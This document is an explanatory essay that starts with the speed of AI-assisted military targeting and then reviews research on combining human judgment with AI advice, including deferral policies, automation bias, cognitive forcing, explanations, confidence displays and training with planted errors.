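Commanders have good reasons to want faster decisions. During a slow review, a mobile missile launcher may move or fire at troops or cities. According to the Los Angeles Times, planners wanted the first strikes on Iran to paralyse its military before it could respond, which required hitting many sites at once. US officials also worry about falling behind China.

Much of the time saved comes from work that involves no decision to attack. In The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, an official at the command that moves US troops and cargo describes a tool that summarises the previous day's movements in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take people four to five hours. Nobody has independently confirmed the figure, but if it is roughly right, staff could spend the hours saved on checking.

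Faster strikes do not necessarily win wars. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. AI does not necessarily make strikes more careful, either. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of early military AI in Somalia, found no evidence that the technology reduced harm.

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* accepts that AI sped up operations but argues that analysts must know when to question it. Human approval does not prove that anyone questioned the system. The Patriot crews, for example, approved attacks on misidentified aircraft. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September.

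The argument for speed is much weaker for buildings than for launchers. The Minab site had been on record for years, and staff could have compared it with recent images long before the attack. If each such comparison took half an hour, checking 1,000 fixed sites would take 500 hours. Analysts who spent 70% of an eight-hour shift on these checks would need about 89 shifts, or ten days for a team of nine. Keeping up with 400 new targets a day would take about 36 analysts. Half an hour is an invented figure and some sites would need far longer, but even several times as many analysts would be a tiny fraction of Maven's 100,000 users. The one person left on Central Command's civilian-harm team would have needed about four months to check the first day's list.

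## Choosing when the AI decides, advises or stays silent

When staff can't check every recommendation, an organisation can let the AI decide some cases alone, show staff the AI's advice on others, and leave the rest for staff to decide without advice. Most decision aids give advice on every case, which is often not the best arrangement.

### How often people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

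| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, on decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, on creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

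AI usually helped people, but on average people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The main exception was tasks that people already did better than the AI. In one experiment, people alone identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI alone with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In the same experiment, the AI alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people alone with 55%. Together they reached 69%, so people would have done better if they had always followed the AI's answer.

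Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Another possible reason is that people adjust too little to advice, which hurts their performance most when the advice is strong, as in the experiments on the contingent criterion model.

Results varied widely around the average, and nobody can tell which of the two is better without testing both. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023. AI has improved greatly since then, so more tasks now probably belong in the last row of the table, where adding a person did the most harm.

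Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no clear difference. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI beforehand. Their average gain was small (0.22), and the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the work is better.

### Why radiologists gained nothing from a good AI

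An experiment with radiologists shows how people can fail to benefit from good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first issued in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with or without the AI's probability for each condition, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers judged their answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

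The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when it was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. An ideal user would never lose accuracy by seeing more information, so the radiologists must have been combining the predictions with their own assessments badly.

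Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made two mistakes, the first of which was giving the AI's evidence too little weight. In the model that best fitted the data, they gave it a weight of 0.26 and their own evidence 0.88, where an ideal user would give each a weight of 1. When the AI's evidence should have raised their estimate of the odds of disease tenfold, they raised it by a factor of only about 1.8.

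Underweighting alone can't explain the harm, because even a small adjustment in the right direction is an improvement. The second mistake, correlation neglect, is the double-counting of shared evidence described earlier, in this case the X-ray, and it can lead to an adjustment in the wrong direction.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow puts the chance at 40%. The AI, using the same shadow, gives 30%. If it usually gives 60% for shadows like this one when the patient is ill, its 30% is a reason for the radiologist to lower the estimate. A radiologist who compares the 30% only with the 10% base rate could mistake it for further evidence of disease and raise the estimate to 50%.

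The radiologists tended to raise their estimates when the AI gave a middling probability, whereas an ideal user would have lowered them. Given how the radiologists used the AI, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases were best decided by either the radiologist or the AI alone. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have been best decided by a radiologist using AI.

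### When overlap makes advice harmful

Amin and colleagues, who model this double-counting, work out how much overlap is too much. They define the overlap λ as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Each source has a precision, which is higher the less its estimates scatter around the truth. For a person who ignores the overlap, the average squared error with the AI's help is:

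error = 1/T + 2λa/T²

Here a is the AI's precision, and T is the total precision of the AI, the person and what was known beforehand. The first term is the error if the sources really were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap.

By this formula, a weak AI does harm when more than half of its evidence is redundant. The table uses 70% overlap and sets the precision of both the person and the prior knowledge to 1.

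| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.512 | Person alone |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.489 | Person with AI |
| 1.2 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.477 | AI alone |

At this overlap, the person and the AI do best together only over a narrow range of AI precision, and above 75% overlap that range disappears. In this model, a strong enough AI always does better alone, but only because the person keeps making the same mistake. A person who used the AI ideally would always add something.

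Unlike this simulated user, the radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, which probably limited the damage from double-counting. Training them to trust the AI more without teaching them about the overlap could therefore make some of their decisions worse. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap.

### The "no free lunch" theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no fixed formula for combining a person's judgment with an AI's is safe in every setting. A designer therefore can't be sure of avoiding these mistakes by using a formula instead of letting the person combine the two.

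The person and the AI are each assumed to give calibrated probabilities, so 80% of the cases that the AI rates at 80% are positive, and the same holds for the person. A fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a yes or no, and the goal is to be right as often as possible. A rule is reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate of the two, whatever the setting. The theorem is that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same party. The only real exception is that it may follow the other one when that one is completely certain, with a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

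An invented set of 100 satellite images shows how a sensible rule can fail.

| Images | Analyst's probability of a launcher | AI's probability | Images with a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 40 |
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 0 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 |

Both are calibrated, and each alone is right on 70 images. But if we follow whichever is more confident, or average the two probabilities, we are right on only 60, because the more confident one is wrong whenever they disagree. Calibration describes only each one's own record, so we can't use it to tell which is right when they disagree.

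Someone with past records of both sets of answers could learn to say "no launcher" whenever the two sets disagree, and would be right on 80 images. That rule would fail on some other set of images, so the records have to come from the setting where people will use the rule.

The theorem is about guarantees, not typical results. Averaging often works well when errors are independent, but designers can rarely count on independence. Peng and colleagues therefore point to two safer options. One party can make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious errors, or the designer can collect data on both and learn which does better in which cases.

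### Learning to defer

One way to use such data is learning to defer, in which a model learns both to answer and to recognise cases it should pass to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the model to minimise the errors of the whole system. If we add a fixed cost c for the person's time, as in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), the loss on each case is:

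loss = [model decides] × [model is wrong] + [person decides] × ([person is wrong] + c)

Each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. The best policy sends a case to the person when the person's chance of error plus c is lower than the model's.

Suppose an analyst and a model have to classify 1,000 images, and asking the analyst about one image costs as much as 0.05 errors.

| Type of image | Number | Model's error rate | Analyst's error rate | Analyst's error rate plus c | Who decides |
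|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 2% | 10% | 15% | Model |
| Snow | 300 | 30% | 20% | 25% | Analyst |
| Decoys | 100 | 40% | 38% | 43% | Model |

The model alone would make 142 errors and the analyst alone 158. Dividing the images between them this way reduces the total to 112. The analyst is slightly better than the model at decoys, but handing over those images would prevent only two errors and have a downside equivalent to five.

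Real images don't come with such labels, so the model has to learn the division from examples. Counting errors gives a training algorithm no smooth slope to follow, so Mozannar and Sontag use a substitute. They add "defer" to the list of possible answers and have the model spread a total probability of 1 over the list:

training loss = −log p(right answer) − [person was right] × log p(defer)

If the person got a training case wrong, the model can lower its loss only by giving the right answer more probability. If the person got it right, giving "defer" more probability lowers the loss too. For the snowy images, where the model's best answer is right 70% of the time and the analyst 80%, a fully trained model would give its best answer 0.39 and "defer" 0.44, so it would pass the image to the analyst. This version leaves out the burden of asking. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this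 loss leads to the best division of cases between model and person, provided the model is flexible enough.

A simpler method is to train the most accurate model possible, then compare its confidence with an estimate of the person's accuracy. This can fail when the model is too small to learn everything. Suppose half the images are clear and half are snowy, and the analyst is right on 98% of the clear ones and 60% of the snowy ones. One model is right on 80% of each kind, and another is right on 60% of the clear images and 95% of the snowy ones. The first model is more accurate alone, at 80% against 77.5%. But if the analyst takes the clear images and the model takes the snowy ones, the team is more accurate with the second model, at 96.5% against 89%.

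Learning to defer requires a record of the person's decisions on cases with known answers. It also assumes that the person's accuracy is fixed, but people may work differently once they know which cases the model handles itself or see its predictions.

### Measuring how people respond to each prediction

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky directly measure V(x), the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing the AI's calibrated probability x that the answer is yes. V(x) includes the effects of trust, bias and effort, so the designer doesn't need a theory of any of them.

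The AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should decide the case if that probability is higher than V(x), and the person should if it is lower.

To test the method, the researchers asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements, could search the web, and earned money for accuracy. They also saw a probability from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, when the experiment took place. The table shows V(x) at three points.

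| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI right | People right after seeing it | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

By this rule, people should decide only when the AI's probability is between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have done better by copying the AI.

V(x) also shows whether to blur the AI's predictions. Suppose the AI gave 24% for half of a set of statements and 81% for the other half. People would be right about 76% of the time if they saw these numbers, but only a little over 62% of the time if they saw just the average, about 52%. V(x) was roughly bowl-shaped throughout, so exact predictions were always at least as good as blurred ones.

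Precise predictions can make people work less. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's prediction was certain than when it was 50%. This only modestly reduced the quality of their own evidence, mostly on statements the AI confidently rated false. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which effort fell so much that people did better with a less precise AI.

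The researchers then used V(x) to predict the results of five policies and tested them on 2,000 new participants.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its prediction on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest without its prediction | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see a three-level signal | 73.2% | 72.5% |
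| People decide everything and see the exact prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without predictions | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, so both the AI and the people added something. But once the AI was deciding the cases it was confident about, showing people its predictions on the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Those predictions were close to 50%, so they gave people very little information.

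Advice still helped when people had to make every decision, which law or public opinion may require. Predictions raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, and a three-level signal worked as well as an exact number.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the system words it or which mix of cases lies behind it. This was not quite true here. People who were shown no prediction did better than expected, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for them. The error was small because their evidence overlapped little with the AI's. It could be much larger in radiology, where the radiologist and the AI look at the same image.

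The two experiments also suggest different remedies for underusing AI. The fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence nearly enough weight but were far too confident in their own. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their view of the AI would have raised it by 0.1. The radiologists had the opposite problem. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves. If so, telling amateurs how accurate the AI is would not help much.

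### Staying silent to keep people listening

V(x) describes the response to one prediction at a time, but advice can also affect whether people listen to later advice. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) models a user whose engagement, the chance of following the AI's advice, changes over time. In the paper's example, a driver who gets collision warnings every time they park in their own garage may start to ignore all warnings.

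In the model, engagement falls by 30% each time the AI gives advice the user didn't need. After five unneeded pieces of advice, a user who started fully engaged would follow the next one only 17% of the time (0.7⁵ = 0.17). Engagement recovers when advice prevents a mistake, or when the user makes a mistake without advice.

The AI can't observe the user's engagement, so it estimates this from the type of situation and whether the user decided correctly. It then looks several steps ahead and weighs the benefit of advising now against the harm of being ignored later. This kind of problem is a partially observable Markov decision process.

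Steyvers and Mayer simulated a user who was always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The best policy for the AI was to stay silent in familiar situations. In a run of 100 decisions, the user was right 91% of the time with well-timed advice, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. Across longer simulations with the same kind of user, well-timed advice beat constant advice by only three percentage points. This advantage disappeared when the user was right 80% of the time or less in familiar situations, because advice was then useful in nearly all situations.

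These simulations use no data from real users and assume that the AI is never wrong and that users can tell whether they needed its advice. The idea fits the evidence that nurses rarely dismissed sepsis alerts when they received very few. But operators tend to treat an aid's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. If a system sometimes stays silent to save their attention, it should show them whether it checked and found nothing or is not advising on this case. Otherwise, a policy meant to prevent ignored warnings could cause omission errors.

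### When the user model goes out of date

All three methods depend on measurements of people who will change. In the launcher example, the analyst should handle snowy images only while their accuracy stays above 75%. If the analyst gets out of practice and their accuracy falls to 72%, the system will keep sending them images that the model should decide. Under the same policy, the fact-checkers' accuracy fell from 73.5% to 72.3% between the two stages, only two months apart, perhaps because the second session was longer.

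The best policy can also change as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, GPT-5.6 Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would leave 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5%, and their help would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points. Even that gain may be overstated, because 12 of the 20 apparent model errors that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

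This estimate needed no new experiment, but it assumes that people shown "80%" by a new model respond as they did in 2024. To check, an organisation could regularly send a small random sample of all its cases to people, some with the AI's prediction and some without. The sample has to include cases the AI would normally decide, or the organisation wouldn't find out if people had become better at them.

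### Losing human review of automated cases

That sample would also address a second objection, that nobody looks at the cases the AI decides. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) offers a way to limit the risk before deployment. Experts judge a set of the AI's answers, and the method then chooses a rule for releasing answers without review, with a statistical guarantee that the share of errors among those answers stays below a set limit.

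In a test on financial-report questions with a 5% limit, the AI could release 2.5% of answers at first and 24.2% after experts had judged more of them. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores from an AI verifier either broke the limit or released at most 1.3% of answers.

The rarer errors have to be, the more answers experts need to check. If an organisation tests a single rule and experts find no errors, it needs 59 judged answers to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. It needs 299 for a limit of 1%, and nearly 3,000 for 0.1%. Evidence that is adequate for financial questions may therefore be far too weak for decisions that could kill someone.

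The guarantee also covers only the kind of cases that the experts judged, and counts all errors equally. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, argue for keeping humans involved in high-risk tasks even when the AI is better on average, because people may catch rare errors with severe consequences. This is a good reason to divide cases by potential harm as well as by the AI's confidence. Bad data can also make an AI confidently wrong, as it could have for a system that relied on the record labelling the Minab school a military target.

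But sending every high-risk case to a person would add little safety if, like the Patriot crews, that person mostly approved the machine's choice.

### The cases left to people become harder

Dividing the work also changes which cases the human handles. In the launcher example, the analyst's error rate would rise from 15.8% on all images to 20% on the snowy ones, even if their skill stayed the same. A manager who compared the two figures might wrongly conclude that the analyst had become careless.

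The analyst's workload also falls by a smaller percentage than the number of cases. If a snowy image takes two minutes and any other image takes one, 1,000 images, 300 of them snowy, take the analyst 1,300 minutes. When the model handles the other 700, the analyst has 70% fewer images but only 54% less work. Staffing plans based on the number of cases would leave too little time for the difficult ones, which analysts would now review without easy cases in between.

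If the AI decides the easy cases, operators can't learn from them and could lose the sense of what is normal that helps them recognise the unusual. The mix of cases can also affect how much evidence operators need before flagging a case. For example, when software clears the least suspicious mammograms in breast screening, cancer becomes more common among the rest.

The fact-checking experiment can't show how people cope with this over months, because each participant judged only eight statements under each policy. An organisation could return some easy cases to the human queue, though this would slightly reduce accuracy. In the launcher example, sending the analyst 50 clear images out of every 1,000 would add about four errors and 50 minutes of work. If the practice and variety raised the analyst's accuracy on snowy images by even two percentage points, that would prevent six errors.

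## Displays, prompts and training meant to keep people checking

Choosing which cases people decide doesn't improve how they use advice on those cases, so designers have also tried changing when the advice appears, what comes with it, and how operators prepare for the aid's mistakes. Every one of these remedies takes time or gives up some of the benefit of good advice, so a fair evaluation has to count those losses as well as how many of the aid's errors the remedy stops people from accepting.

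### AI first or person first

Most aids show their output as soon as the case opens. Operators can instead read the case alone and record an answer before seeing the output, then decide whether to change their answer. This way, they search the whole image before a mark can draw their eyes to one spot, and they have their own opinion to compare with the advice.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants. A few of those studies looked at the order of display. Agudo and colleagues (2024) ran experiments in which 80 and 160 people judged a defendant's guilt. Those who saw the AI's assessment first were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

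In a study of 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists, Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found drawbacks to both orders. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first made more accurate diagnoses, but its mistakes also influenced them more. Doctors who answered first tended to stick to their own view if the AI disagreed, and to trust the AI too much afterwards if it agreed. In the baggage-screening experiments described earlier, the order made little difference.

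Reading first should therefore suit tasks where the operator is about as good as the aid, or where the aid often misses things. If the aid is much better, operators who stick to their first answer lose much of the aid's benefit.

The person-first procedure also takes longer. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of older software in which radiologists who saw its output from the start read faster than radiologists without it, but detected a smaller share of abnormalities. Hurrying the procedure could defeat its purpose. In a 2023 experiment by Cao and colleagues with 40 people, having less time for the final decision made people rely more on the AI's answer, while a longer first look made them trust their own.

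### Cognitive forcing

A cognitive forcing function makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by requiring them to give their own answer first or by imposing a delay. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their analysis included 199 online participants. For each pictured meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that was similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

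In the ordinary designs, people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
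| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on those meals. Forcing made no clear difference to overall accuracy, so people probably used the AI's correct advice slightly less. The table implies that when the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing.

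If those figures hold, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the AI is right, so it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about one time in five. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about four points, which would be worthwhile only if the errors it prevents are more than five times as harmful as those it adds. This is a rough calculation from rounded averages, and the five-point loss could be due to chance.

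People also rated the forcing designs as more complex. The three designs did not differ clearly from one another, so a designer can't use the experiment to choose among them. According to Romeo and Conti, forcing helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the AI's biasing effect. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that, among 214 people writing with AI help, a prompt about the assumptions behind the AI's plan reduced overreliance the most, without adding to their mental load. Unlike a delay, a prompt like this shows people what to check.

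A delay can also take up much of an operator's time. In the workload example, an operator who needed 75 seconds per check could handle about 34 cases an hour before reaching 70% utilisation. A 30-second wait in each case would lower that limit to 24 if the operator couldn't use the wait for other work.

### Explanations and heat maps

An explanation should show operators why the aid gave its answer, so they can reject it if the reasons are bad. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often don't make their decisions more accurate. Some people treat an explanation's mere presence as a sign that the system is competent. Long or technical explanations add mental work, while very simple ones can mislead. In a 2021 study of 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, the simplest explanations did the most harm when the AI was wrong.

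An explanation that makes people accept more right advice and more wrong advice has only changed their criterion for accepting it.

In medical imaging, the usual explanation of an AI system's answer is a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the answer. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues asked 92 radiologists to give each breast in 15 mammograms a BI-RADS category. The radiologists could click to see a suggestion that they believed came from an AI system, and the researchers had made 8 of the 30 suggestions wrong. Some saw no explanation, some saw a heat map, and some saw a heat map and a chart of the features behind the suggestion.

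The radiologists chose the right category 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Their errors did not differ significantly between the three explanation groups. Romeo and Conti say the heat maps helped when the AI was right and encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, but the original paper reports no such difference.

The study could easily have missed a moderate effect, because its two parts divided the 92 radiologists among seven groups of about 13. Radiologists opened the heat map in 83% of the cases where they had one, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%, so we can't tell whether the chart would help someone who read it. A senior radiologist drew the heat maps by hand, and those from a real system may be harder to interpret.

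Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found signs of harm. They asked 94 student and qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands, first unaided, then with a heat map, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. On abnormal X-rays, accuracy fell from 66% to 58% after the heat map and rose to 72% after the diagnosis. (A table in the same paper gives 63%, 59% and 70%.)

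These participants were right only about half the time unaided, and 43% used a mobile phone, so the results are weak evidence about performance in a proper reading room. The AI also diagnosed only 12 of the 21 examinations correctly. Still, the drop suggests that a heat map can lead people to abandon a correct finding.

Explanations help when people can check them quickly. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with AI help. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. Tracing a path through a maze, for example, is easier than finding one. A heat map on a mammogram doesn't save this effort, because the radiologist still has to judge the tissue.

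Designers should therefore look for evidence that could quickly prove the aid wrong. For the school in Minab, that might have been a recent satellite image shown beside the old database entry, each with its date.

### Showing the AI's confidence

A confidence percentage beside each answer is meant to show operators which answers most need checking. It can do so only if the aid gives lower percentages to answers that are more likely to be wrong.

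Suppose an aid is right on 80 of 100 satellite images. It shows 95% confidence on 60 of them and gets 57 right, and it shows 58% confidence on the other 40 and gets 23 right. If an analyst who would be right on 70% of those 40 takes them over, the analyst and the aid together get 57 + 28 = 85 right. If the aid showed 80% confidence on every image, its confidence would still match its overall accuracy, but the analyst couldn't use it to choose which images to check.

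Confidence scores mislead people when they stay high on wrong answers. In Rainey and colleagues' study, the AI was 99.3% confident that one abnormal examination was normal. The system had done well on its original test images but much worse on X-rays from a hospital, so good results on one set of images did not guarantee reliable confidence scores on another. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell from 59% to 49% after they had seen all its output. The study can't separate the effect of the confidence score from that of the diagnosis, because the two always appeared together.

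Showing people the AI's actual confidence doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In the meal experiment, showing some people the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain made no clear difference to how well they did. Seeing the AI's probabilities helped the fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments but not the radiologists.

Feedback meant to match people's trust to the system's reliability has been disappointing too. Romeo and Conti cite a 2025 study of 160 students managing simulated uncrewed vehicles, in which such feedback did not help them recognise wrong recommendations.

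### Supporting reasoning without a verdict

People who must answer before seeing the AI's answer still end up comparing two finished answers. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that answering first can anchor people on their own answer, and that people must still work backwards to make sense of the AI's. They describe systems that take part earlier in the decision, some by presenting evidence for and against several possibilities without recommending any, and others by asking questions about the person's reasoning. The paper does not include an experiment.

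Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied this approach in sepsis treatment. Doctors must decide how much fluid to give and when to start drugs that raise blood pressure, and guidelines leave much of this to their judgement. The researchers built eight "reasoning cues", pieces of AI-derived information that might help a doctor think. One highlighted unusual features of the case, and others showed what doctors had done for similar patients. One prototype estimated the patient's risk of needing a second drug under whichever plan the doctor selected. The set also included a recommended plan for comparison.

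The researchers observed and interviewed six intensive-care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while they decided on difficult cases. Some cues helped physicians resolve contradictions in the case, and others led them to consider alternatives. Physicians valued cues that gave them new information and fitted the decision they were making.

This is useful evidence about how doctors think with such tools, but it doesn't show that they treated patients better. Better treatment is also hard to measure in sepsis, because nobody can be sure at the time which plan is best.

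*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System* had shown that a suggested route could narrow pilots' thinking. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) reports a similar effect in pilots choosing where to divert a flight. Recommendations kept them from thinking beyond the options the system offered, and reviewing those recommendations used up the time they might have saved. Continuous support, which helped pilots think ahead during normal flight, encouraged them to form their own plans. But if they were interrupted between normal flight and the emergency, they tended to go back to judging the system's output, so this kind of support may fail when pilots need it most.

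Recommendations were still useful when they challenged an option the pilot already favoured. This suggests a compromise in which the system supports the pilot's own planning and recommends an option only afterwards, to test the plan.

### Warnings and accountability

An easier remedy is to tell people that the aid makes mistakes or that they will have to answer for the decision. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues compared the two in *Check the box!* (2023). Ninety-three people, mostly psychology students, acted as recruiters and chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. An AI dashboard rated the applicants but made three mistakes per job, such as failing to recognise one applicant's academic title. Participants could find the mistakes only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

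One group read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. Another read that the law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the choice, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. A third group received only basic instructions.

The warning about errors led people to check more, but the message about responsibility did not. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this correlation doesn't show that the warning improved their choices.

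General warnings may not be enough for professionals. In a second part of their study, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed some radiologists a video about the pitfalls of medical AI and others a positive video, a balanced one or none. The groups' errors did not differ significantly. The warning given to recruiters may have changed their behaviour because it told them what to do about possible mistakes. The two studies also measured different things, checking among the recruiters and errors among the radiologists.

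*Check the box!* describes an earlier experiment in which participants who were held accountable for their overall performance checked more and made better decisions. Romeo and Conti doubt that accountability works by itself, because it doesn't make checking easier.

Accountability can also make people defer too much to the machine, as with the radiologists who felt legally obliged to follow up doubtful marks. If operators expect blame mainly for overruling the machine, they have a reason to agree with it.

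Adding a second person does not reliably solve the problem either. *Check the box!* describes another experiment in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than those who were only prompted to verify it.

### Practising with an aid that fails

Ordinary practice doesn't cure complacency, because a reliable aid rarely fails during training. If image-analysis software is wrong on one image in 200, about 78% of trainees (0.995⁵⁰) would see it make no mistakes in a training day of 50 images.

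Trainers can keep people checking a system's output by planting errors in it during training. *Check the box!* reports that researchers have tried this in several simulated process-control tasks. People who had experienced the system's errors in training checked more and relied on it less in later tests.

Reducing reliance helps only if people were relying on the system too much. Romeo and Conti describe a 2022 experiment in which 116 people saw either an AI's strengths or its weaknesses first. Those who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do.

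Planting five errors among the analyst's 50 training images would make the software look 20 times more error-prone than it is, so trainers should tell trainees the real error rate afterwards. They should also choose errors typical of the system, so that trainees learn which cases to check. The effect of the training may fade after months without a visible failure, and the organisation would then need to repeat it.

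### Cadets, civilians and stated reliability

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) examines whether military education helps people use advice well. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point used the shape of each aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university.

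The civilians came from a 2022 survey experiment of 9,000 adults in nine countries, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024). People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and reliance levelled off among those with the most. A brief introduction to AI might therefore make people overconfident in it, although the survey compared different people and did not track how individuals changed as they learned.

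Cadets and civilians did the same task. They gave a first answer within seven or ten seconds, then usually saw advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
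| Changed their answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Although it is sensible to trust a tested system more, the description in this experiment was unrelated to accuracy because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

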